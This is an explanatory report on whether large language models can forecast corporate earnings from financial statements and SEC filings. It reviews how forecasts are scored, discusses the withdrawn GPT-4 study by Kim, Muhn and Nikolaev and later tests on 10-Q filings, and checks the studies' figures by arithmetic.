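# Can large language models predict company earnings from financial disclosures, and how stable are their forecasts?

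## What exactly is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Earnings forecasting means estimating a company's profit before the company reports it. Investors want these estimates because a share's value depends largely on the company's future profit, and securities analysts at banks and brokers publish them. For about half a century, accounting researchers have tested statistical formulas against analysts' forecasts. The newest method uses large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training enables them to read a set of accounts and answer questions about it.

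Two studies that compared large language models with analysts reached different results, but both can hold because the studies used different documents, questions and scores. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the balance sheets and income statements of US companies and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. With a prompt that led it through the analysis step by step, GPT-4 was right more often than professional analysts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 models the text of quarterly reports and asked for the next quarter's earnings figure. The models did not consistently beat individual analysts.

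### The documents around a results date

US companies publish their results in stages. According to *How to Read an 8-K*, an investor bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, many companies issue a press release and at the same time file it on Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait for the next regular report. Shortly afterwards, managers discuss the results on a conference call, known as the earnings call. The press release only summarises the accounts. The full statements follow in the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or the annual report (Form 10-K).

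The 10-K is the most complete of these documents. It contains an independently audited income statement, balance sheet and statement of cash flows, along with descriptions of the business and its risks. Companies file the shorter 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. Both forms include Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), where management can "tell its story in its own words" (SEC, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*). The rules require the MD&A to cover known trends and uncertainties that could materially affect results, so forecasters take an interest in it. In the 45,964 quarterly filings that Wang and colleagues collected, the median MD&A was 6,494 words long.

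A company's quarterly earnings are usually public before its 10-Q appears, so a test that gives a model the filing only makes sense if the model forecasts a later period. Wang and colleagues therefore chose as their target the quarter after the one the filing covers.

The SEC's proposed rule *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies replace their quarterly 10-Qs with a half-yearly Form 10-S. The form would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends, according to PLI's *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The rule was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when a group of Wharton professors criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). If companies took up the option, forecasters would have fewer filings to read and fewer results to check their forecasts against.

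### Direction, surprise and the figure itself

Earnings per share (EPS) is a company's profit for a period divided by its number of shares. Suppose a company called Alder earned $2.00 per share last year. Three analysts forecast $1.90, $2.05 and $2.20 for this year, so the consensus, which is their average, is $2.05. Alder then reports $2.01.

Alder's reported earnings of 2.01 per share can be used to score three kinds of forecast. The first is the direction of earnings, which is up from 2.00. The second is the earnings surprise, which is reported earnings minus the consensus. Here it is −0.04, so Alder missed the consensus even though its earnings per share grew. The third is a point forecast of the earnings figure itself, which can be close to 2.01 or far from it. For example, one model might forecast 1.99 and another 2.60.

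| Forecast | Error | Direction (against 2.00) | Beat or miss (against 2.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.02 | fall: wrong | miss: right |
| 2.60 | 0.59 | rise: right | beat: wrong |

The forecast of 1.99 is nearly exact and closer than the consensus, yet it fails a direction test. The forecast of 2.60 passes, although it would badly mislead anyone who used it to value Alder's shares. A direction forecast ignores the size of the change, so a rise of one cent and a rise of three dollars count as the same event.

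Kim and colleagues chose to forecast the direction of earnings because it is a specific, measurable outcome, earlier accounting research had used it, and, they argue, most signals in quantitative trading models are binary. Their prompt also asked GPT-4 whether the change would be large, moderate or small, which recovers a little of the information about size that direction leaves out. Still, a model that scores well on direction may be wrong about how much a company will earn, and one with a small average error may fail to predict a turn from growth to decline.

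### Which EPS, and whose consensus?

"Earnings" has two common meanings in these studies. GAAP earnings per share (EPS) follows Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the official US accounting rules. Street EPS, the version analysts usually forecast, leaves out one-off items such as the cost of closing a plant. Companies may also publish their own adjusted figures, but the SEC requires them to show how these differ from the closest GAAP measure.

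Suppose that Alder's 2.01 is a GAAP figure that includes a charge of 0.30 per share for closing a plant, so its street EPS is 2.31. An analyst who forecast street EPS of 2.30 was off by one cent, but mistakenly comparing that forecast with the GAAP figure would give an error of 29 cents. The choice of measure can also reverse the direction of the change in earnings. With a charge of 0.32, GAAP EPS would have fallen to 1.99, while street EPS would still have been 2.31.

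Kim and colleagues found that street and GAAP EPS moved in the same direction in about 90% of cases. They derived the analysts' predicted direction from street EPS but scored it against the actual change in GAAP EPS. This mismatch favoured the analysts, who scored slightly lower when the researchers used street EPS for both prediction and outcome. The results were similar when the researchers dropped the cases in which the two measures disagreed. Wang and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using GAAP EPS for both forecasts and outcomes.

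The consensus also depends on which analysts' forecasts are included and how they are combined. Both groups took the forecasts from I/B/E/S, a commercial database that also records the matching results. Kim and colleagues used the median of the forecasts issued within a month of the previous year's results, and required at least three of them. Wang and colleagues used the mean of the forecasts that existed before the 10-Q. The date probably matters more than the choice between median and mean. An analyst forecasting in June has seen one or two more quarterly reports than one forecasting in February, so the June consensus is harder to beat for a model given only last year's accounts.

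### Why annual earnings resist prediction

From one year to the next, a company's EPS behaves much like a random walk, a series in which each value equals the last one plus a change that nobody can foresee:

EPS next year = EPS this year + unpredictable change

Evans, Njoroge and Ow Yong (2013) explain in *An Examination of the Statistical Significance and Economic Implications* that if earnings followed a random walk exactly, the best forecast of next year's figure would be this year's figure. A rise and a fall would then be equally likely. For Alder, the random-walk forecast is 2.00, which misses by one cent but doesn't predict whether earnings will rise or fall.

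Earnings drift upwards a little and are only slightly predictable. *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) compared analysts with the rule "same as last year" over 25 years of US data. Eleven months before the announcement, the analysts' forecasts were closer on average by 0.35% of the share price, or about ten cents on a 30-dollar share. In the month of the announcement, when three of the four quarters were already public, they were closer by 2.82% of the share price. Over horizons of nearly three years, the simple rule was more accurate. Guessing that the last change will repeat does no better than chance, and was right 49.11% of the time in the analyst sample of Kim and colleagues.

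Statistical models have improved only slightly on the random walk. Evans and colleagues built one from accounting variables whose one-year forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier models by 0.07% of the share price, or about one cent for a company that earns one dollar a share and trades at $15. *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* presents a more recent method, which predicts a company's earnings from those of similar companies in the past. It also beat the older models, but analysts were still more accurate one year ahead. Because these gains have been so small, predicting the direction of earnings correctly 60% of the time is a real achievement for a language model, even if the number sounds modest.

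Unlike annual earnings, quarterly earnings are seasonal. A retailer's Christmas quarter resembles the previous year's Christmas quarter more than it does the autumn. Bradshaw and colleagues note that elaborate time-series models consistently beat a simple random walk at forecasting quarterly earnings. Success rates for next-quarter and next-year forecasts are therefore not comparable.

### How a language model arrives at a forecast

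A language model writes its forecast one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt containing the documents and the question, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick depends on a setting called temperature. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the chance of picking token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. As T falls toward zero, the choice concentrates on the most likely token. Suppose that, for Alder, a model gives "increase" a probability of 58% and "decrease" 42%. At temperature 1 it will answer "increase" in about 58 runs out of 100, and at temperature 0, in principle, in all of them. Both Kim and colleagues and Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0. The probabilities depend on the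 model's training data as well as the prompt. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain nothing. For the version of GPT-4 that Kim and colleagues used, this was April 2023, so a test on earlier years risks look-ahead bias, since its training data may include the results.

### Scores for direction

A direction forecast has four possible outcomes. Let TP be the number of rises that the model forecast as rises, TN the falls it forecast as falls, FP the falls it forecast as rises, and FN the rises it forecast as falls. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model got right:

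accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of cases in which the more common outcome occurs. In Kim and colleagues' full sample of 150,678 company-years from 1968 to 2021, earnings rose in 55.5% of cases, so always predicting an increase would have been 55.5% accurate. The base rate also matters for beat-or-miss forecasts, because companies beat the consensus more often than they miss it.

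Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rate on rises and the success rate on falls:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

A program that always gives the same answer gets 50% on this measure, whatever the base rate. The F1 score, which Kim and colleagues report beside accuracy, combines precision (how many of the forecast rises came true) with recall (how many of the actual rises the model caught):

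F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TN does not appear in the formula, so correctly forecast falls do not directly raise the score. To illustrate, suppose two forecasters predict 1,000 invented cases with the real base rate, 555 rises and 445 falls. One always forecasts an increase, and the other gets 60% of the rises and 60% of the falls right.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
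| Always "increase" | 55.5% | 50.0% | 71.4% |
| Right on 60% of rises and 60% of falls | 60.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

The forecaster with no skill has the highest F1 by a wide margin. Kim and colleagues report an F1 of 63.45% for GPT-4 on the full sample, the highest in their comparison with specialised statistical models. That ranking is meaningful only alongside the accuracy figures, because a bias towards predicting "increase" is enough to raise F1.

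### Scores for the figure

For point forecasts the usual score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result over n cases:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − actual|

For Alder the two errors are 0.02 and 0.59. Averages across companies are harder to interpret, because an error of 50 cents is small for a company that earns 40 dollars a share and very large for one that earns 30 cents. Dividing each error by actual EPS adjusts for this, but it produces very large values when EPS is close to zero. Bradshaw and colleagues found that, for forecasts made 35 months ahead, almost 32% of analysts' errors exceeded 100% of reported earnings, so they divided by the share price instead. A few extreme companies can also dominate a mean, so it helps to report the median error as well.

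The last score compares the model with the consensus case by case:

share closer than consensus = (number of cases with |forecast − actual| < |consensus − actual|) / n

On Alder, a forecast of 1.99 wins this comparison and 2.60 loses it. The score is robust to outliers, but it ignores the margin of each win. It also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared their models with individual analysts, using the median, best-quartile and smallest analyst error on each event. Individual analysts are generally easier to beat than the consensus. Their mistakes partly cancel in an average, so the error of a mean forecast cannot exceed the average of the individual errors. Alder's three analysts are out by 0.11, 0.04 and 0.19, but their consensus is out by only 0.04. A model that forecast 1.95, with an error of 0.06, would beat the median analyst and lose to the consensus.

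Whether the model has seen the consensus also matters. In their fullest set of inputs, Wang and colleagues gave the model the analysts' mean forecast. In one version, they asked the model only for an adjustment, which they added to that mean. A model that always answered zero would then reproduce the consensus, so its mean absolute error would equal the analysts' and none of its forecasts would be more accurate than theirs.

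## Can a model tell from the accounts alone whether earnings will rise or fall?

Judging by the best-known test, a model can do so slightly better than a very simple guess, but the researchers have since withdrawn their paper. Kim and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, removed the names and dates from the accounts of thousands of companies and gave them to GPT-4. It correctly predicted whether earnings per share would rise or fall the following year in about 60% of cases, compared with about 53% for analysts. The working paper appeared in May 2024. On 20 February 2025, Kim and colleagues withdrew it "temporarily" to review the findings, because a co-author who tried to replicate some of the analyses had found inconsistencies in the data and the results.

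Other researchers still cite the withdrawn paper. *FinCall-Surprise* (2025), a benchmark for predicting earnings surprises, cited it eight months after the withdrawal. However, a reviewer for the journal PeerJ quoted the withdrawal notice in a report published in its *Review History* and recommended citing something else. The paper's numbers are provisional until the Chicago authors finish their review, but they are still worth examining because the last full draft, from November 2024, contains enough detail to check several of its claims by arithmetic.

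### Earlier models of earnings direction

Accounting researchers were predicting the direction of earnings long before language models existed. Ou and Penman (1989), in *Financial Statement Analysis and the Prediction of Stock Returns*, reduced each company's accounts to about 60 numbers, mostly financial ratios, and used logistic regression to turn them into a probability:

P(rise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

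Here the x's are the company's ratios and the b's are weights the researcher estimates from past data. Working stepwise, Ou and Penman estimated the equation, kept only the statistically significant variables, and estimated it again. This kind of logistic regression adds up the effects of the variables. It can't learn, for instance, that rising inventories are a bad sign when sales are falling but harmless when sales are booming, unless someone adds a variable for that combination.

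Later methods find such combinations automatically. *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data* (Chen, Cho and colleagues, 2022) used models made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no questions about their accounts, and the model combines the trees' predictions. The inputs were 13,881 items from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings.

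Kim and colleagues built their own versions of these models to compare with GPT-4. One was a stepwise logistic regression on 59 of the 1989 variables. They dropped the price-earnings ratio because a share price is not part of the accounts. Another was a neural network with the same 59 inputs and two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, so it can learn how variables interact. They trained both models on five years of data, used them to forecast the following year, and then moved the window forward a year. They gave GPT-4 one company at a time, without this training or any examples of how earlier cases had turned out.

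### What GPT-4 saw and what it had to do

The accounts came from Compustat, a commercial database. Kim and colleagues kept companies with a financial year ending on 31 December, total assets above one million dollars and a share price above one dollar, and they excluded balance sheets that did not balance. This left 150,678 company-years from 15,401 companies, for the financial years 1968 to 2021.

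They put every set of accounts into one standard layout, with two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements. They removed the company's name and replaced the years with t, t−1 and t−2, so that GPT-4 could not recognise the company and recall what happened next. They also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the companies anyway, and concluded that it could not. GPT-4 received no management commentary, industry information or economic news, all of which analysts have.

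The model was GPT-4 Turbo, in a version from January 2024, at temperature 0. With a simple prompt, the researchers just showed it the accounts and asked whether earnings would increase or decrease. They also wrote a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. This prompt cast GPT-4 as a financial analyst and led it through four steps:

1. Identify notable changes in the accounts.
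2. Compute key financial ratios, writing down each formula first.
3. Interpret the ratios in economic terms.
4. Weigh all of this up and predict an increase or a decrease.

GPT-4 also had to explain its prediction in a paragraph, label the expected change as large, moderate or small, and rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

Suppose Alder's sales grew from $400 million to $440 million while its operating profit fell from $48 million to $44 million. In the first step, GPT-4 would note that sales rose and profit fell. In the second, it would define operating margin as operating profit divided by sales and calculate that the margin fell from 12% to 10%. In the third, it might attribute this to costs rising faster than prices. In the fourth, it might predict a moderate decrease in earnings, with a confidence of 0.6.

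Writing the steps out helps because each token a model produces depends on the text before it. Once the model has written down the 10% margin, that figure can influence whether the next word is "increase" or "decrease". *AI vs Humans*, a blog post by Portrait Analytics, a company that builds AI tools for investment research, makes a similar point: GPT-4 could not "think harder" about one word than another, so the prompt had to make it write out its reasoning. Many newer models reason at length without being told to, so the gap between the two prompts might be smaller for them.

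### The scores

Kim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with analysts on the 39,533 company-years, from 1983 onwards, for which at least three analysts had issued forecasts. Earnings rose in 56.3% of these cases, so the accuracy of both GPT-4 and the analysts needs to be compared with the 56.3% that would come from always predicting an increase.

| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeat the direction of the last change | 49.11% |
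| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within one month of the last annual results | 52.71% |
| Analysts, up to three months after | 55.95% |
| Always "increase" | 56.3% |
| Analysts, four to six months after | 56.58% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.35% |

GPT-4 with the longer prompt was nearly eight percentage points more accurate than the analysts' first forecasts, but always predicting an increase would also have beaten both those forecasts and GPT-4 with the simple prompt. By months four to six, even with newer quarterly reports, analysts were barely more accurate than this rule. Even the most accurate fifth of analysts, chosen by their record in the previous year, were right in only 56.75% of the forecasts they made within a month of the results.

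The rivals in the full sample were the statistical models, and here the base rate was 55.5%.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise logistic regression | 52.94% | 57.23% |
| Always "increase" | 55.5% | 71.4% |
| Tree-based model | 58.85% | not given |
| Neural network on items from the two statements | 60.12% | 61.30% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.31% | 63.45% |
| Neural network on the 59 variables | 60.45% | 61.62% |

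The difference between GPT-4 and the neural networks is not statistically significant. A general-purpose model matched one trained specifically for the task, which is perhaps the study's most interesting result and deserves the emphasis the paper gives it. The claim that GPT-4 had the highest F1 score of all the methods is much weaker, because always predicting an increase gives a higher score.

The logistic regression surprisingly did worse than always predicting an increase. Rises would have been more common than falls in its training data, so even if the 59 variables had been useless, it could have predicted a rise every time. It probably fitted patterns in each five-year window that did not last into the next year. Whatever the reason, beating this model is only weak evidence of GPT-4's forecasting ability.

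### How much of the 60% is skill?

GPT-4 beats "always increase" by 4.8 points in the full sample and about four in the analyst sample. This lead could come from skill at telling rises from falls, or largely from favouring the more common answer. Kim and colleagues did not report balanced accuracy, which would distinguish the two explanations, but it can be calculated from the figures they did report.

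Take all quantities as shares of the 150,678 cases. GPT-4's errors, FP + FN, are 1 − 0.6031 = 0.3969. Putting this into the formula for F1 gives

0.6345 = 2TP / (2TP + 0.3969), so TP = 0.3445

Earnings rose in 0.555 of cases, so the rises that GPT-4 missed are FN = 0.555 − 0.3445 = 0.2105. Then FP = 0.3969 − 0.2105 = 0.1864, and TN = 0.445 − 0.1864 = 0.2586. Per 1,000 companies:

| | Earnings rose | Earnings fell | Total |
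|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicted a rise | 345 | 186 | 531 |
| GPT-4 predicted a fall | 210 | 259 | 469 |
| Total | 555 | 445 | 1,000 |

As a check, the table implies that GPT-4 predicted a rise in 53.1% of cases, and the authors report 53.0%.

GPT-4 correctly predicted about 62% of the rises and 58% of the falls, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two) is about 60%, against 50% for a program that always gives the same answer. GPT-4 predicted rises slightly less often than they occurred, so its accuracy did not come from over-predicting them.

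GPT-4's skill is modest, though. When it predicted an increase, earnings rose 65% of the time, compared with 55.5% for companies in general. When it predicted a decrease, earnings fell 55% of the time, compared with 44.5% in general, so nearly half of its predicted decreases were wrong.

### Were the analysts a fair benchmark?

Critics objected early on that the study compared street forecasts with GAAP results, so Kim and colleagues reran the comparison on narrower samples. When they dropped the 12% of cases in which the two measures moved in different directions, analysts scored 53.15% and GPT-4 60.15%. When they kept only companies whose two measures had always agreed, about 42% of the observations, the scores were 53.29% and 60.51%. The mismatch between street and GAAP earnings therefore explains less than one point of the gap between GPT-4 and the analysts. Removing accounts that companies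 later restated also made little difference, with analysts scoring 52.92% and GPT-4 59.54%.

A more serious difficulty is that the analysts forecast a figure, which the researchers converted into a direction by checking whether the median forecast was above the previous year's EPS. This conversion can misrepresent what an analyst believes. Suppose Alder's latest EPS is 2.00, and an analyst sees a 60% chance of 2.10 next year and a 40% chance of 1.70. The analyst's average expectation is 0.6 × 2.10 + 0.4 × 1.70 = 1.94. The Chicago scoring counts this as a predicted fall, although the analyst thinks a rise is more likely. It also counts a consensus one cent above last year's figure as a full prediction of a rise, when the analysts may expect no change.

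Analysts also have reasons to publish something other than their best guess. Portrait Analytics reported that analysts often say they don't want to stray far from company managers' guidance, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that analysts do not always have an incentive to be accurate. In the draft, however, the analysts' first forecasts implied a rise in only 51.8% of cases, although earnings rose in 56.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier research, because forecasts made early in the year usually err on the high side and one would expect analysts to predict too many rises.

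GPT-4 seems to have done worse than analysts on the task they actually perform. *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts*, an analysis of 2,344 earnings press releases, found its forecasts less accurate than the analyst consensus. Kim and colleagues mention a similar finding in an early draft of *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* by Li, Shen and colleagues (2024). The Chicago result does not contradict these findings, and it doesn't support the broader claim that GPT-4 forecasts earnings better than analysts do.

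The more useful finding may be that GPT-4 and the analysts were wrong about different companies. In a regression that included both, a predicted increase from GPT-4 was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance that earnings rose, and one from the analysts' first forecasts with an 11-point higher chance. Cases were then sorted by how biased analysts were expected to be, based on characteristics such as the company's size, debt and losses. In the quarter of cases with the least expected bias, the effect was 7.5 points for GPT-4's prediction and 17.5 for the analysts'. In the quarter with the most, it was 34.1 and 9.3. The pattern was similar for companies about which analysts disagreed. If these results hold up, GPT-4 helps most where analysts are least reliable and adds little where they forecast well.

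### When the predictions were right

GPT-4's accuracy varied widely from year to year. It was 72.96% for 1972 and 48.86% for 2009, which is worse than tossing a coin. Kim and colleagues point to sharp drops in 1974 (the oil shock), 2008 and 2009 (the financial crisis) and 2020 (Covid-19). Accuracy fell from 67.53% in 1973 to 57.32% in 1974, and it was 51.06% in 2008 and 50.25% in 2020. The neural network's accuracy also fell, to 50.62% in 2008 and 49.72% in 2020. A company's accounts for one year don't reveal a recession that begins in the next, so any method that relies on them will fail in such years. Kim and colleagues found the drops reassuring, because a model that remembered the crisis would have predicted more falls in earnings.

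GPT-4's accuracy also fell by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 5.4 points over the whole period, and averaged 58.01% over the last ten years of the sample. Because the neural network's accuracy fell at nearly the same rate, the paper concludes that the cause must lie in the data rather than in GPT-4, and that accounting numbers have become less informative about future earnings.

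The base rate may explain part of the trend, however. By the calculation above, GPT-4 correctly predicted a rise in 60% of all cases in 1972, its best year, so earnings rose at 60% of companies or more. If its errors split evenly between missed rises and missed falls, the base rate was about 73%, and always predicting an increase would have matched GPT-4's accuracy. The other high-accuracy years in the 1970s also have high F1 scores, which suggests that most companies' earnings were rising then too. Inflation probably contributed, because it raises profits in dollars even when the business isn't growing. When years in which most companies' earnings rise become rarer, a forecaster's accuracy falls regardless of the quality of the accounts.

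GPT-4's predictions were somewhat more accurate when it was more confident. It was right 62.44% of the time in the quarter of cases where it stated the highest confidence, and 59.86% of the time in the quarter where it stated the lowest. The gap was wider when the researchers measured confidence by the average log probability GPT-4 assigned to the tokens it wrote, which shows how sure it was of its wording throughout the analysis. On this measure, the top quarter was right 63.15% of the time and the bottom quarter 58.54%. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it predicted a large change (62.03%) than a small one (60.22%). These differences are too small to identify a group of near-certain forecasts, since even the most confident quarter was wrong more than a third of the time.

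GPT-4 made more mistakes with companies that were small, heavily indebted or loss-making, or whose earnings were volatile. Analysts also had trouble with small and loss-making companies, but less than GPT-4 did, presumably because analysts know things about these companies that the accounts leave out. The neural network's accuracy fell more than GPT-4's. Reducing a company's size by one standard deviation lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 3.4 points and the network's by 5.5. This may be because the network learns from frequent patterns and has seen fewer unusual companies, whereas GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about business in general.

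The choice of companies alone can change measured accuracy by more than three points. When Kim and colleagues tested only the companies that Chen, Cho and colleagues had studied, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 64%. Accuracy figures from different samples are therefore hard to compare without the base rate for each. Some earlier studies also leave out cases where a model's estimated probability is close to 50%, which makes the remaining predictions look better. The Chicago figures, by contrast, include every case.

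### Combining the numbers with GPT-4's own text

Combining GPT-4 with the neural network would bring no gain if both did the same calculation. To test this, Kim and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to convert each of GPT-4's written analyses into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content. They then trained another neural network to predict the direction of earnings from those numbers. For this test they also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen rise above a randomly chosen fall. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

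| Input to the neural network | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the financial statements | 60.12% | 59.13% |
| GPT-4's text | 58.95% | 64.22% |
| Both | 63.16% | 65.90% |

The combination was about three points more accurate than the accounts alone, which is a substantial gain for this task. The gain is slightly odd because GPT-4 had only the accounts to work from, so its text can't contain new facts about the company. But it can add general knowledge of business, such as which ratios matter and what several changes together usually mean.

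The researchers also left out parts of the text to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell from 58.95% to 55.65% without the ratio analysis, and to 57.11% without the trend analysis. It barely changed, at 58.88%, without GPT-4's closing rationale for its prediction, the part a reader would most naturally turn to.

The 63.16% accuracy in this experiment comes from a statistical model that researchers trained on past outcomes. GPT-4 only supplied some of the model's inputs. A firm that wanted the higher accuracy would need a database of past results as well as a prompt.

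### What does not add up in the draft

The published withdrawal notice does not specify which numbers are wrong. The November 2024 draft contains a few inconsistencies, but there is no evidence that they are the ones the co-author found.

The clearest inconsistency is in the comparison of GPT-4 with the neural network. GPT-4 is more accurate in all 54 years, by about 0.9 percentage points on average, but less accurate overall, at 60.31% against 60.45%. These results cannot both be right if both models forecast the same cases, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the yearly figures.

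Some of the F1 scores are also inconsistent with the other numbers. In the analyst sample, GPT-4 predicted a rise in 55.5% of cases and earnings rose in 56.3%. Together with an accuracy of 60.35%, that implies an F1 of about 64.5%, but the draft gives 60.90%. For the neural network in the full sample, the same calculation gives 63.2% instead of 61.62%, which would remove nearly all of GPT-4's lead on this score. There are smaller errors too, such as the analysts' accuracy at six months, which is 56.58% in the text and 56.68% in the table. Correcting these errors would not change the broad finding that GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, but they are a reason to disregard differences of a point or less between the models.

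Outsiders' first doubts were about the trading results. Kim and colleagues simulated a strategy that each year bought shares in the companies whose earnings GPT-4 most confidently predicted would rise and bet against those whose earnings it most confidently predicted would fall. They measured the strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility of the returns. When every share had the same weight, the ratio was 3.36, or 2.84 after modest trading costs. When larger companies had larger weights, it was 1.47, compared with 1.79 for the neural network. Portrait Analytics found it hard to believe that a strategy with a ratio above 2 was "sitting in the open". The 1.47 figure is more relevant to a large investor, because much of the apparent profit came from small companies.

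The same three authors have withdrawn a second paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), which studied whether ChatGPT's summaries of company documents help investors. They withdrew it in October 2025 because a co-author's attempt to replicate key results "did not yield results supporting the reported findings". The paper did not test earnings forecasts, so the failed replication is not direct evidence about the GPT-4 study. SUERF, an association of central bankers, academics and practitioners, has also taken down *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis* (2024), a policy brief in which Kim and colleagues summarised that study's results. SUERF says the brief will probably return after revision.

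### Would a newer model do better?

No journal version of the study is known, nor is any rerun of the same test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models could plausibly do better, since those of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 did much better than the older GPT-3.5 in the study. But GPT-4 and two neural networks with different inputs all scored about 60%, so the limit may well lie in the accounts, which contain little about next year's demand, prices or one-off charges. The combined model's score of 63.16% shows that there was some room for improvement in 2024, though not a great deal.

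The closest later test is in *EDINET-Bench* (2025), a set of financial tasks based on Japanese companies' annual reports. One task is to forecast next year's earnings from the current report. Many of the language models struggled with it, and *EDINET-Bench* suggests that a single year's report is not enough to predict the next year's earnings. Giving the models the report's text as well as its numbers did not improve their forecasts.

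## How close do models come to the actual earnings figure?

Most studies that ask models for the earnings figure itself have found them less accurate than analysts. *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts*, for example, found this for GPT-4. Three tests from 2026 use newer models and richer inputs, but some of their numbers need checking before use.

Analysts are hard to beat on next-quarter EPS, even for a model trained to forecast it. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a neural network that reads figures in sequence. Its median error on annual EPS was at least six percentage points smaller than the analysts', whose forecasts were too high by a median of about 13%. On quarterly EPS, the analysts were more precise than the network, although the network still beat a random walk by more than six points. Shortly before a quarterly announcement, analysts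 usually have recent results and guidance from managers, which probably leaves less room for optimism.

### Two ways of asking for next quarter's EPS

Wang and colleagues ran 13 open models, which anyone can download, on 10-Q filings from 2001 to 2024. The models ranged in size from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Eight were general-purpose and five were adapted to finance.

In the fullest version of the test, each model received the MD&A, which the researchers shortened to 12,000 words where necessary by cutting from the middle. It also received the company's rank on eleven measures, such as revenue, EPS and debt, among companies that filed on the same day, along with the number, mean, median and spread of analysts' forecasts. The ranks didn't include dollar amounts, so the model could get the level of EPS only from the MD&A or the analysts' forecasts.

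With the direct prompt, the model gave an EPS figure. It could start from the consensus and depart from it where the MD&A justified a revision. With the anchored prompt, it gave only an adjustment to the consensus, between −$3 and +$3.

Wang and colleagues told the models to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the filing contained strong evidence for a larger one. For Alder, whose consensus is 2.05, an adjustment of −0.05 gives a forecast of 2.00. Both prompts contained the consensus, but only the direct prompt allowed forecasts far from it.

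### Where the forecasts fell among the analysts'

Wang and colleagues gave each forecast a percentile, the share of analysts whose own forecasts were no higher. Alder's analysts forecast 1.90, 2.05 and 2.20, so a forecast of 1.99 is at the 33rd percentile, one of 1.80 at zero and one of 2.60 at 100. The direct forecasts averaged the 43.4th percentile, and the averages of individual models ranged from 36.6 to 49.3, so the models were slightly pessimistic compared with the analysts.

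An average percentile near 50 doesn't show that individual forecasts were close to the analysts', because a model that was below every analyst half the time and above every analyst the other half would also average 50. Only 41.1% of the direct forecasts fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts, while 35.0% were below all the analysts and 23.9% were above them all. Counting forecasts below the range as 0 and those above it as 100, the forecasts inside the range averaged about the 47th percentile, since (43.4 − 23.9) / 0.411 = 47.4. Most of the pessimism came from having more forecasts below the range than above it.

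The 41.1% of model forecasts that fell within the analysts' range also needs a benchmark, because analysts disagree with each other. If n analysts cover a company and another of the same quality joins them, the new analyst's forecast will be the highest or lowest with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 50% with three analysts and 20% with nine. The models' forecasts fell outside the range 58.9% of the time, more often than an extra analyst's would have unless very few analysts covered the typical company.

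With the direct prompt, the strongest models came closer to reported EPS than the median analyst in roughly 40–43% of cases, whereas a randomly chosen analyst would do so in about half. The same models beat every analyst in roughly 22–25% of cases. By comparison, if three analysts cover a company, a fourth of equal quality would beat all three a quarter of the time.

Most of these earnings were public before the models' training ended, and Wang and colleagues masked company names only in their separate test on share returns. If the models remembered any of the earnings, these figures overstate their forecasting skill.

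### Why anchored forecasts looked more professional

| | Direct figure | Adjustment to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average percentile among analysts | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Lowest and highest model average | 36.6 and 49.3 | 29.5 and 75.3 |

Anchoring moved the forecasts closer to the analysts' forecasts but not to the actual results, and the mean absolute error against reported EPS rose. The share of cases in which a model beat the median analyst rose by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.535), while the share in which it beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. Llama-Fin-8B was the only anchored model to beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5%.

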